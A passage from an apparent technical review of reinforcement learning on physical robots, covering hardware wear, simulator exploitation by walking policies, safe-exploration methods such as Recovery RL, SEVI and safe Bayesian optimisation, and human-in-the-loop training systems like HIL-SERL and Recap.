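where 1.2 is the mass in kilograms, 9.8 the acceleration due to gravity and 0.16 the length of the lower leg in metres. The knee motors can supply 0.82 continuously. A $500 version with plastic gears needs 0.54 but can supply only 0.28, and its motors tend to overheat. In a test with a heavy load on its back, one of them shut down after about 30 minutes.

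The robot is rewarded for the distance it moves in a given direction, and that direction reverses when it leaves a circle of 30 cm radius, so no one has to carry it back. Lupu and colleagues tested two algorithms on this task, with five runs of 80 minutes each. SARSA(λ), a simple method that chose among eight prepared leg movements, produced a slow walk of 2 to 4 cm per second within about an hour. Soft Actor-Critic, which controlled the joints directly, also learned to walk in every run. For this algorithm, they cut the initial period of random movement from about 10 minutes to 4, partly to spare the robot.

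Practice still wore the robot out in ways its designers had not expected. Repeated steps made holes in the feet, changing their structure while the robot was learning to use them, so the team added printed rubber-like "socks". The feet also scraped dust from the fibreboard floor, and the dust changed their grip. During development, a hip cover broke, leg housings cracked and some plastic gears wore down. Vibration loosened a power connector just enough to interrupt communication for an instant, and the researchers needed an oscilloscope to find the cause.

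A leg broke in one of Lupu and colleagues' learning runs, possibly because a screw was missing, but they repaired it within 10 minutes and continued. People also had to stop some runs to untangle the robot from its cables. This happened more often with Soft Actor-Critic, which moved the robot more. The overhead rod that Ha and colleagues used might have prevented some of these stops, and Lupu and colleagues plan to try a similar system.

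### Policies that exploit the simulator

Many current walking policies are trained in simulators, where falls do no damage. But a policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. In early tests, the simulated version of the Open Ant earned a high reward by jittering its feet very fast, which made it slide along the floor. The physical robot could not move this way. The researchers changed how the simulator handled contact between the feet and the floor until the jittering no longer worked.

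Even with the corrected simulator, the best policy in simulation was not the best on the robot. The researchers picked policies that had reached 13 to 23 cm per second in simulation and ran each on the robot for 10 minutes. All of them walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth.

Lupu and colleagues point out that learning on the robot avoids this problem, because the robot practises on real floors with real motors. But this approach does not protect against a badly chosen reward, as the A1's dives showed, or stop a robot from relying on something that will later be missing, such as the supporting arm used by Hu and colleagues.

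### How often do learning robots break?

Few papers give enough information to answer this. None of the walking experiments above reports breakages per hour of practice, although Lupu and colleagues list what broke and how they fixed it.

*ROBEL* (2019), which introduced a low-cost robot hand and a four-legged robot, is a rare exception. Over about a year, one laboratory trained its robots for roughly 9,000 hours and broke 19 of the 150 motors it had bought. Another trained for 5,000 hours and broke 10 of 40. Both sites broke about one motor every 480 hours. The figures combine the two kinds of robot and include early, less reliable versions. Screws also worked loose, probably because of vibration from repeated impacts.

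At this rate, a robot that learns to walk in 20 minutes would lose a motor about once in 1,450 runs. An experimenter who did four runs would probably not see a motor fail, although a large fleet would have a broken motor every day.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) records one such day, in which 96 robots practised handling tasks such as packing phones for a total of 660 robot-hours. The researchers logged 30 faults on 22 robots. Most were computer or network problems, but nine were hardware faults, such as trouble with joints, batteries or sensors. Hardware faults therefore occurred once every 73 robot-hours on average, though half of them lasted 8 minutes or less. All the faults together took up only 1.3% of the operating time, partly because the other robots could carry on while one was down. None of these robots was learning to walk, so a similar fleet of humanoids would probably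 do worse.

A single robot has no such reserve. *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024) reports a learning experiment on a soft robot that ran for 7.25 days in total. A hardware failure ended the last and longest session.

Counting broken parts also misses gradual changes. ToddlerBot once walked in place for 19 minutes without falling, but as its motors warmed up, they behaved less and less like those its policy had trained with, and it fell more often. Wear has a similar effect over longer periods. Ibarz and colleagues report that in extreme cases a walking policy stopped working after a few weeks because the robot had changed so much.

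## Recovery RL: limiting what the robot may try

Padding, ropes and spare motors limit the damage when a walking robot falls. They help less when an arm is working on a circuit board, where one hard push can break a connector. Another approach is to check each action before the robot carries it out and replace any that look dangerous. Recovery RL does this with a learned estimate of risk, while older methods from control engineering try to prove that an action is safe.

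### A limit that has to hold during training

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm to the usual goal of earning reward. At each step t, the robot receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t, which is 1 if it has broken a safety rule, such as touching an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

where E is the average over attempts and d is the number of violations allowed per attempt. Alternatively, the limit can apply to the chance that an attempt includes any violation at all:

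P(at least one violation) ≤ ε

A robot can meet one of these limits and exceed the other. If one robot bumps into things ten times in one attempt out of every 100, and another bumps into something once in every tenth attempt, both average 0.1 violations per attempt. But the chance of a violation in any given attempt is 1% for the first robot and 10% for the second.

Many algorithms try to meet the limit only in the finished policy, so the robot may do a lot of damage before then. Safe exploration requires the limit to hold throughout training as well.

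This is demanding because small risks add up. Suppose each command independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a violation. Over 500 commands, or 50 seconds for the plug-inserting arm, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. To keep that chance to 1%, the risk per command would have to be about 0.002%. Even then, a session of 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one violation.

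The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) saw two problems with this and similar methods. A single policy has to pursue two conflicting aims, which can make it worse at the task, and it usually has to commit many violations before it learns what to avoid.

### A critic trained on accidents

Recovery RL uses two policies. The task policy learns only from the task reward, and the recovery policy takes over when the risk of violating a safety constraint gets too high. Before training either policy, the researchers record examples of violations, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle from many starting points. The recordings don't need to show the robot attempting the task.

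From these examples, the program trains a risk critic:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if situation s is already a violation, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ_risk is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The formula resembles an ordinary value estimate, but it carries future risk back to earlier situations instead of future reward. If a collision is certain to happen in three steps, the estimate is γ_risk³.

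At every step, the task policy proposes an action. The robot carries it out if

Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε_risk

and otherwise carries out an action from the recovery policy, which is trained to lower the estimated risk. Leave No Trace has a similar rule for early aborts, but its reset policy heads all the way back to the start. Recovery RL only moves the robot to a nearby situation with less risk, and the task policy then continues.

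The risk estimate is discounted by γ_risk for each step before a violation, so the threshold ε_risk is not a plain probability. In the main experiment on a physical robot, γ_risk was 0.55 and ε_risk was 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps scores 0.55⁵, or just over 0.05, so the recovery policy takes over. If the collision is ten steps ahead, it scores only 0.003 and the task policy stays in control. With γ_risk = 1, the estimate would be the actual probability of a future violation. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues mapped the estimates for simulated mazes, high values of γ_risk marked such large areas as risky that safe and unsafe places became hard to tell apart.

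When the recovery policy takes over during training, the program stores the result under the action that the task policy proposed, rather than the one the robot carried out. The task policy can then learn that pushing towards an obstacle only gets the arm pulled back. Without this relabelling, it may go on proposing the same push, and in tests it rarely completed the task.

### Mazes, blocks and a surgical robot

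Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In four, a point had to navigate past walls or obstacles. In the other two, a gripper had to pull a red block from among others without toppling any. In all six, violating a safety constraint ended the attempt.

They scored each method by

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

over the whole of training, and Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best of five earlier safe-learning methods. This ratio can hide a large number of accidents. A robot with 299 successes and 99 violations scores 3, the same as one with 2 successes and no violations. The researchers plotted the violation totals as curves but did not tabulate them. On the block task without a moving obstacle, the curves show both the most successes and the fewest violations for the version of Recovery RL that plans its recovery actions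 with a learned model of the scene. A version without such a model did much worse on both block tasks.

The physical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Using images from an overhead camera, it had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The critic was trained beforehand on 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which were violations. Recovery RL was compared with only two other methods, so the hardware test was narrower than the simulated ones. One method ignored the constraint, and the other used an automatically adjusted penalty. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL scored about three times higher than the better of the two, generally with more successes and fewer violations.

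In the simulated block task, the recovery policy was already in control during more than 95% of the remaining violations. The critic had flagged the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not use the warning. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations. The critic had missed all of these collisions, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented them.

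Most of the benefit came from the examples recorded in advance. Performance on the block task dropped sharply without them, but dropped much less when the researchers stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during practice. They normally used 20,000 recorded steps for this task, 363 of them violations, but 1,000 were enough for good results.

### How many accidents remain on a physical arm?

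*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, and replaced the risk critic with a model that predicts the next few steps and checks them for violations. In simulation, this system had fewer failed attempts than one using Recovery RL's critic on all four tasks. The largest proportional reduction was on a task with a rolling ball, from 1,687 failed attempts to 879 over a million steps of practice. It still failed hundreds or thousands of times on every task.

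On a physical Franka arm, the method reduced failures by 73.1% on average across three tasks, with 50 practice attempts per task. The arm had to push an object without hitting a wall, push another past a flower that a person kept moving, and kick a ball without sending it out of bounds. Li and colleagues counted every unsafe step as a failure, so one long contact with the wall counted several times, and the number of separate accidents may have fallen by a different percentage. A person also spent 30 to 60 minutes per task recording demonstrations, including deliberate failures.

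In the other study, *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a Franka arm on a task much like the plug example: picking up a USB connector and inserting it into a slot on a motherboard. Pressing too hard or entering a forbidden area of the board counted as an unsafe event. For each method, they ran three training sessions of three hours and tested each final policy on 50 attempts.

| Method | Unsafe events per three-hour session | Final success rate |
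|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery policy with an ordinary risk critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk estimate only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

SEVI's main change is that the recovery policy also takes over when the critic has too little data to judge an action. For each action, the critic outputs an estimate of the risk together with a measure of its uncertainty:

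σ² = β / (ν · (α − 1))

Here ν is the amount of evidence behind the estimate, while α and β describe how widely the true values may scatter. With α = 2 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 1 when ν is 1 and 0.1 when ν is 10. The limit for the USB task was 0.45, so the arm would carry out the action only when ν is 10, and only if the risk estimate was also below 0.65.

Adding the uncertainty check halved accidents and improved the final policy. The result is fairly convincing, because the counts varied by only about four between sessions and all the recovery methods shared the same recovery policy. But 15 unsafe events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu state that the method cannot guarantee zero violations.

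The critic was also much less reliable in new surroundings. In familiar conditions, it flagged 82% of the attempts that became unsafe, but this fell to 57% with unfamiliar objects on the board and the cables rearranged. The ordinary risk critic did worse in both cases, at 58% and 51%.

Avoiding accidents doesn't necessarily reduce the supervision a robot needs. A risk critic would not interrupt an arm that hovers above its target, for example, because hovering is safe. Deng and colleagues tested *Failure-Aware RL* as one of the comparison methods for their own system, on five tasks with another arm. It did reduce the share of steps with human intervention, from 34.3% to 24.6%, but average success was 77%, compared with 81% without it. That drop could easily be chance, since each figure comes from 100 attempts.

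### Tuning a quadrotor without crashing it

Safe Bayesian optimisation is more cautious. It usually adjusts a few settings of a controller engineers have already designed, and it tries a new setting only if results from similar settings suggest it is safe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, reported the first use of the method on a physical robot.

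They tuned two numbers that determine how strongly a small quadrotor reacts to errors in its position and to its own speed. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the quadrotor had to move one metre to the side. A program scored the flight, updated its predictions for the other settings and chose the next setting to try. It began with a setting known to be safe, though the quadrotor flew badly with it.

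The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an expected score μ(a) for each setting a, with a standard deviation σ(a) that grows with distance from the settings already tried. A setting counts as safe if

μ(a) − β · σ(a) ≥ J_min

where J_min is the lowest acceptable score and β sets the safety margin. With β = 2 and J_min = 0, a setting with an expected score of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 is allowed, because its lower bound is 2. A setting with an expected score of 8 and a standard deviation of 5 is not, because its lower bound is −2. Among the safe settings, the program considers those that might be the best and those that might show other settings to be safe. It then tries the one with the most uncertain score.

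The quadrotor made 30 such flights without scoring below the threshold and ended up with a smooth, fast response. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, an ordinary optimiser would have started with a setting that makes the quadrotor unstable, because the model's predictions were most uncertain there.

A controller that scores well can still fly unsafely. For example, one that reacts very strongly may follow its path well on average but overshoot. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the method to several separate safety measures, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight. Each measure has its own model, and a setting has to pass on every measure.

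The guarantee is that, with high probability, no trial in the whole series breaks a limit. It assumes that at least one safe setting is known at the start, that measurement errors are well behaved, and that the scores change as smoothly as assumed in the model. The program finds only the best setting it can reach through safe ones, so it won't find a better setting on the other side of an unsafe region.

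The smoothness assumption is the weakest part. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, point out that the proof requires a particular value of β, but most implementations use a convenient constant instead, usually 2, and so lose the theoretical guarantee. The 2015 quadrotor experiment also used β = 2, so its 30 safe flights are good evidence that the method worked there, but the proof did not cover them. Calculating a valid β requires a bound on a technical measure of the unknown function's complexity, and engineers currently have no way to derive that bound from what they know about a machine. In numerical experiments, incorrect bounds led to significant safety violations.

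Fiedler and colleagues propose relying on two quantities that engineers are more likely to know: the largest possible measurement error E, and the fastest rate L at which the score can change. A measured score y at setting a then guarantees that the true score at another setting a′ is at least

y − E − L · |a′ − a|

If y is 5, E is 1, L is 20 and the minimum score is 0, any setting within 0.2 of the tested one is safe. This is guaranteed if E and L are correct. The researchers tested their method only on mathematical functions, without a robot.

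None of this extends easily to a neural network. The quadrotor program compared 10,000 combinations of two settings, on a grid with 100 values for each. Six settings with 100 values each would give a trillion combinations. Fiedler and colleagues have a variant that needs no grid and handles a moderate number of settings, but SEVI's policy has more than 65,000 adjustable numbers between its two hidden layers alone.

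### Filters that correct each command

A safety filter leaves the policy alone and checks only its commands, so the size of the network doesn't matter. Engineers describe the safe situations with a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If h also satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

for some command in every safe situation, it is called a control barrier function. At each step, the filter selects the command closest to the policy's choice that meets this condition. The safe region then becomes harder to leave the closer the robot gets to its edge.

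For a gripper moving towards a wall, h can be the remaining distance, and the condition becomes a speed limit of α times that distance. With α = 2 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 20 cm per second from 10 cm away, at up to 2 cm per second from 1 cm away, and not at all once it reaches the wall. With this limit enforced, a randomly exploring policy could send any command without driving the gripper into the wall.

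The proof assumes that the distance is correct and that the arm moves as commanded. If the sensor overstates the distance by 1 cm, the filter still allows 2 cm per second at the moment of contact. A heavy arm moving at 1 metre per second also needs 10 cm to stop if it can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. If wear or a heavier load reduces that rate to 4, the arm needs 12.5 cm, and a filter still set to 5 acts too late. Berkenkamp and colleagues make the same point about methods based on a model of the robot in general, because engineers have to specify the model and its possible errors in advance, accurately enough for the proof to hold.

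*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that in simulation, a valid safety filter prevented all violations during training, and reward was at least as high as with the comparison methods. When the filter was learned and only approximate, some violations remained, but far fewer than with the comparison methods.

Newer methods try to combine such proofs with learning. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates a minimum probability that the robot will stay safe, but violations still occurred during training, mostly early on. *CAPSULE* (2026) uses methods from control theory to correct actions, which reduced but did not eliminate violations in simulated walking tasks. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduced falls in simulations that included a four-legged robot, but it depends on a hand-designed safe region and a recovery controller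 that can fail. Its developers warn that it does not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

### Examples of harm, or a model to trust

A learned risk estimate needs examples of harm, which safe exploration is supposed to prevent. A safety proof doesn't need such examples, but it requires a reliable model of the robot and its surroundings, and engineers often turn to learning because they don't have such a model.

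Thananjeyan and colleagues accept that their method requires violations. They argue that people can supervise these violations beforehand, or reuse accidents recorded during other tasks, so that the robot has fewer uncontrolled violations later. The violations also don't have to be harmful. In a second experiment on the surgical robot, the obstacle was an invisible forbidden zone that the robot could enter without causing damage. In the USB experiment, the critic learned from excessive force and entry into forbidden areas, without needing examples of a broken motherboard.

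The robot can also have its accidents in a simulator. *SLAC* (2025) trained a set of basic movements for a physical robot in simulation, with penalties for collisions, excessive force, and large or sudden actions. The same penalties worked for all its physical tasks. Training in simulation avoids collecting examples of harm on hardware, but it protects the robot only against dangers that the simulator reproduces well.

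These answers work well when the harm is a scratched board or a lost ball. They are less convincing when a mistake is serious, because they can require many examples of failure. Shithil and Liu used 50 failed attempts just to set SEVI's two thresholds for each task. SEVI avoided about 41 unsafe events per session compared with training without a safety layer, so it would take more than one session to make up for those 50. A critic that misses 43% of unsafe attempts when the cables are rearranged also should not be the only protection for someone's hand.

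Supporters of proofs can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if its errors have known limits. Engineers usually know an arm's top speed and reach, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest that physical knowledge or a detailed simulation can also supply the bound L. Wider margins can allow for what remains unknown, but they restrict what the robot can do. A filter that keeps the gripper 2 cm from every surface would stop it from inserting a plug, which requires contact. The force at which a pin bends depends on the plug, the angle and the cable, which are much harder to model than the arm.

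This suggests dividing the work between fixed limits and a risk critic. Engineers can set limits on the arm's position, speed and force from what they know about the arm, and these limits hold regardless of what the policy has learned. The risk critic can handle objects that nobody has modelled, where an occasional mistake is acceptable. Shithil and Liu list a closer combination with formal safety methods as future work. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that Recovery RL would have theoretical guarantees similar to those of earlier control methods if the robot's dynamics and a safe region were known.

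### Does a collision have to end the attempt?

In Recovery RL's experiments, a violation ended the attempt, as is standard for robots learning to drive around obstacles. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) questioned this convention in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*. A robot that has just hit a chair leg could learn a lot from that difficult spot, but an immediate reset moves it somewhere else.

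They allowed the robot K collisions per attempt. Each collision still carried a penalty of −10, and the critic treated it as the end of the attempt, so later rewards could not make up for it. But the robot stayed where it was and kept trying until it had collided K times, reached the goal or run out of time.

A budget of two worked best. In one simulator, the robot reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer steps than with immediate resets. After 50,000 steps, its success rate in an unfamiliar layout was 80%, compared with 74%. But with a budget of 50, it did worse than with immediate resets throughout training, probably because a stuck robot repeatedly recorded the same collision. This fits what Wu and colleagues found for lost objects: a reset is most useful when the robot can no longer learn from the scene in front of it.

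Wang and colleagues did all the training in simulators, then ran the finished policies on three real robots, two with wheels and one with four legs. In four cluttered rooms, the policies trained with a budget of two reached their targets, while those trained with immediate resets got stuck or hit something. The researchers describe individual runs and report no success rates for the physical tests.

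The study therefore doesn't show that a physical robot should keep going after a collision. In a variant that discarded near-identical collisions from the training data, the simulated robot still collided 231 times during training with a budget of two, and 5,587 times with a budget of 50. A slow robot with a rubber bumper might withstand 231 collisions, but the experiments did not measure damage. The simulator also freed a stuck robot at the next automatic reset, whereas a person may have to pull a real one out from under a desk.

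## People who coach and step in: HIL-SERL, Recap and RL tokens

A person watching the arm can usually recognize danger without the recorded accidents that a risk critic has to learn from. If a plug is about to go in crooked, the operator can take control for a few seconds, straighten it and hand control back.

Such a takeover can prevent damage, such as a bent pin, and rescue an attempt that would otherwise end with the plug on the floor and a manual reset. It also gives the robot a recording of what to do in a situation that its own policy got it into. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such situations, because a skilled operator rarely ends up with the plug at a bad angle.

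These aims can conflict, because an operator who steps in early to protect the plug gives the robot less chance to learn where its mistakes lead.

### HIL-SERL: coaching an arm for an hour or two

Researchers have compared many later systems with HIL-SERL. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented the method in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, where they used it to train one or two robot arms on 12 tasks. The arms learned to insert memory cards into a computer motherboard, assemble an IKEA shelf, stretch a timing belt over pulleys, flip an object in a pan and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower.

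Before practice, Luo and colleagues steered the arm for about five minutes to collect images of success and failure for training a success detector. They also recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations. During practice, an operator watched with one hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm when pushed or twisted. The researchers found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

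The algorithm gives these corrections extra weight. It draws half of its training examples from a store of human data and half from a store of everything recorded during practice. Takeovers go into both stores, while the policy's own movements go only into the practice store. With 2,000 steps of human data and 20,000 steps of practice, for example, a step from a takeover would be drawn 11 times as often as one of the policy's own.

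Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly steering the arm all the way to success, because this makes the critic's estimates too high and training unstable. For example, if a person takes over after a crooked grip and completes the task, the recording shows that grip followed by a reward the policy could not have earned by itself.

Every finished policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts, which supports a failure rate below about 3% on each task. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours, except for the timing belt, which took 6. Policies trained only to imitate people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, although on most tasks they had a similar number of demonstrations and corrections. They also took longer per attempt, 9.6 seconds compared with 5.4.

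The operator steered the robot for much of the early practice, but takeovers became shorter and rarer as the policy improved, and by the end none were needed. Without takeovers, even with 200 demonstrations, success at inserting a memory card fell to 48%, and fitting a car dashboard panel failed every time. Flipping the object in the pan still worked every time, so the value of takeovers depends heavily on the task.

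Besides the operator, a controller running 1,000 times a second helped protect against damage. It treated the arm as if a spring were pulling it towards its target, and it limited how far that spring could stretch. For instance, with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 cm, the spring could pull with at most 10 newtons. After the robot assembled the motherboard, the computer started up normally. This suggests that practice was gentle enough for delicate parts, but Luo and colleagues do not count how often a takeover prevented damage.

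The number of recorded steps, at ten per second, gives an estimate of how long the arms spent attempting each task.

| Task | Training time | Time attempting the task | Reset | Success by imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 90 min | 53 min | Scripted | 29% |
| Car dashboard | 120 min | 60 min | By a person | 41% |
| Timing belt | 360 min | 180 min | By a person | 2% |
| Jenga block | 75 min | 17 min | By a person | 8% |
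| Flipping an object | 60 min | 42 min | Scripted | 46% |

Across all 12 tasks, the arms spent about 12 of the 24 hours of training attempting the tasks. The rest went on resets, pauses and computation. People reset the scene by hand for at least five of the tasks, and they still had to do this after they stopped taking over control of the arms.

### Recap: learning from good and bad attempts

HIL-SERL trains a separate small policy for each task. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence applied a related idea to a whole VLA with a method called Recap. Recap also learns from practice and takeovers, but it can handle jobs that last several minutes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it in *π*0.6* to train two-armed robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

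The VLA first learns a task from demonstrations. The robot then makes a batch of attempts, some alone and some with an operator who can step in. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. The program then trains a value function on all the data collected so far to predict how many steps remain before success. Each step has a reward of −1, so a situation with 1,000 steps to go has a value of about −1,000. A failed attempt ends with a large penalty.

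The program uses these predictions to judge each action by what happens over the next 50 steps, or one second:

A = r_total + V(later) − V(now)

Here r_total is the reward earned during that second, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. Suppose a robot folding a shirt is predicted to need 1,000 more steps. If the prediction falls to 900 after one second, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is ahead of schedule. If the sleeve slips and the prediction falls only to 980, the advantage is −30.

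Each action then gets a text label, "positive" or "negative", depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive, so "positive" roughly means better than average. The VLA trains on all the data, including the failures, with the label as part of its input, so it learns both kinds of action. When the robot later does the task for real, the program always supplies the positive label so that the VLA produces the better kind.

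Actions from takeovers always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This is reasonable if the operator is good at the task, but a clumsy correction also goes into the data as an example to follow.

Recap updates the policy between rounds of practice, whereas HIL-SERL updates it during practice. In each round, the researchers collect a batch of data, retrain the policy and send the robot back to work. Retraining always starts from the original pretrained model, which keeps errors from building up over several rounds. According to Amin and colleagues' 2026 conference version, one round averages about 200 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

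### What Recap achieved, and what people still did

The clearest gains were in throughput, the number of successes per hour. On the two hardest tasks, espresso and a varied pile of laundry, throughput more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. The baseline was a model already trained on demonstrations of the same task, so the gains came from practice and corrections. Success was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

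The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. This is impressive endurance, but Amin and colleagues do not report how many drinks it made or how often someone helped. If each attempt took 200 seconds, the time limit in their tests, the robot would have made 234 attempts. A 90% success rate would then mean about 23 failures, some of which might require someone to clean up spilled coffee.

For espresso, the researchers collected 429 training attempts with human corrections and 414 without. At 200 seconds each, the corrected attempts would have taken about 24 hours of an operator's attention. The researchers also collected 287 attempts with corrections for the varied laundry and 360 in each of two rounds for the boxes. People also had to judge the results. For laundry, they checked how well the robot had folded each item and where it had put it, then combined these judgments into a single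 label.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that Recap still relies on people for labels, takeovers and resets. The paper does not give the number of resets or how long they took. A real box factory needs less resetting, since each finished box goes into a crate and the next attempt starts with a new sheet of cardboard, but somebody still has to deal with the failures.

Some improvements did not require takeovers. On T-shirts and shorts, the robot practised without corrections for two rounds of 300 attempts, and its throughput rose by 50%. People found it hard to correct the robot as its speed approached that of an expert operator.

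In another laundry experiment, meant to stop the robot from folding a shirt with the collar facing down, two rounds of practice raised success to 97%. Amin and colleagues describe this as learning without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction attempts for the same experiment, so the result doesn't show whether practice alone was enough.

### RL tokens: a small policy that edits a large one

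Retraining a whole VLA is too slow for a robot to learn between attempts. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* described a faster method for the most delicate part of a task. For example, a VLA may pick up an Ethernet cable reliably but have trouble inserting the connector.

The method adds a small network that compresses the VLA's internal representation of the scene into a summary called an RL token. A second network has to reconstruct the original representation from the token, to make sure the token keeps the important details. After this training, the VLA and the summary network stay fixed. A policy and critic then learn from the RL token, and both are small enough to update hundreds of times a second on the robot.

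The small policy also receives the movement that the VLA proposes, and learns to edit it. Training rewards edits that the critic rates highly but discourages large departures from the proposal. In simplified form, the policy maximises

Q(s, a) − β · |a − a_VLA|²

where a_VLA is the proposed movement, a is the edited one and β sets the price of changing it. With β = 0.1, an edit of size 1 is worthwhile only if it raises the estimated value by more than 0.1. An edit of size 3 would have to raise it by more than 0.9. During training, the program sometimes hides the VLA's proposal, which keeps the small policy from simply copying it.

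Staying close to the VLA also limits erratic exploration. An untrained policy might swing the connector across the table, whereas one that adjusts a sensible approach mostly tries slightly different angles and pressures. But the penalty only discourages straying from the VLA's actions. It does not cap the force, and it gives no protection if the VLA itself is about to push in the wrong place.

Physical Intelligence tested the method on driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The most precise stages became up to three times faster. On the Ethernet task, the median attempt took 66 steps after practice, compared with 228 for the original VLA and 146 for a person steering the arm. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than the fastest human demonstration.

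### What if the overhead disappeared?

Learning the Ethernet task required 15 minutes of robot data, but the whole session took two hours because of resets and other overhead.

Without this overhead, training would be eight times faster. Even perfectly automated resets would save less than that, because some of the overhead is not reset time, and a machine also needs time to pull out a cable. If an average attempt lasted three seconds, the 15 minutes would contain 300 attempts, with 21 seconds of overhead per attempt. Reducing that overhead to 10 seconds would shorten the session from 120 minutes to 65.

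Making the robot move fast enough to halve the length of each attempt would save much less, only 7.5 minutes. Halving the number of attempts would save about an hour, because it would also remove the overhead of those attempts. Algorithms that learn from fewer attempts therefore still matter when resets take up most of the time.

Faster resets would not reduce wear, because the connector would still have to enter the socket just as many times. The robot would also need just as many success labels. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reproduced the method for a comparison, lists three jobs for people: resetting the scene, labelling success and deciding in every attempt when the small policy should take control. Takeovers to correct the small policy's movements are optional.

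### UniIntervene: noticing that nothing is happening

Operators also step in when an attempt is safe but making no progress, for example when a connector keeps sliding around the edge of its socket. Deng and colleagues developed UniIntervene to automate this part of the operator's work.

It estimates the value V of the current attempt, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at success, and checks whether V has been rising. Its measure of trouble is

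R = (1 − V) · Σ γⁱ · (ε − ΔV)

where ΔV is the change in value at each recent step, ε is the expected progress per step and γ gives older steps less weight. Suppose V should rise by 0.02 per step but has stayed at 0.3 for five steps. Ignoring γ, R is 0.7 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.07. The same delay at V = 0.9 gives only 0.01, because the task is nearly finished. Looking at several steps also prevents a brief drop in value, which is normal when the arm adjusts its grip, from causing an interruption.

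When R gets too high, the robot can reuse help that a person gave earlier. The program searches a memory of past takeovers for a similar situation and finds a better position that the robot reached later in that attempt. A recovery policy then moves the arm towards that position.

Human steering fell on each of the five tasks, as it did overall. The share of steps under human control dropped from 32.3% to 12.1% for inserting a memory card and from 49.8% to 24.1% for folding a towel. Average success was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, but with 100 test attempts per method this difference could be chance. HIL-SERL succeeded on 85% of memory-card attempts here, below the 100% in Luo and colleagues' tests, so its results do not always carry over to another laboratory.

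People still had to provide the takeovers that filled the memory. Deng and colleagues expect the system to be less reliable with failures the memory does not cover, and they say a person remains important for rare or unsafe ones.

### AutoSERL: one demonstration in place of an operator

AutoSERL takes its corrections from a simpler source, a single recorded demonstration of each task, whose path guides the robot during practice (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*).

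If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the path, the program brings it back to within 5 mm. The relevant part moves forward with time, and the program never pulls the arm back towards a point it has already passed. If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the socket, the program treats it as stuck, moves it to a safe position and replays the next part of the demonstration. Once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten corrections, the program switches the corrections off.

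On six tasks, including inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon, policies trained with AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts without corrections. Training took 8 to 45 minutes. HIL-SERL trained two minutes faster on inserting a USB connector and equally fast on two other tasks, but took 48 to 70 minutes on the three hanging tasks, compared with 25 to 35 for AutoSERL. A version with 20 demonstrations and no corrections succeeded in at most 20 out of 50 attempts after the same training time as AutoSERL.

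These results are a good reason to use automatic corrections when a task has one obvious path. But the main tests used the same starting arrangement every time, and a single path gives the robot little guidance if a mug has rolled behind the drawer. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, and AutoSERL still learned better than the version without corrections.

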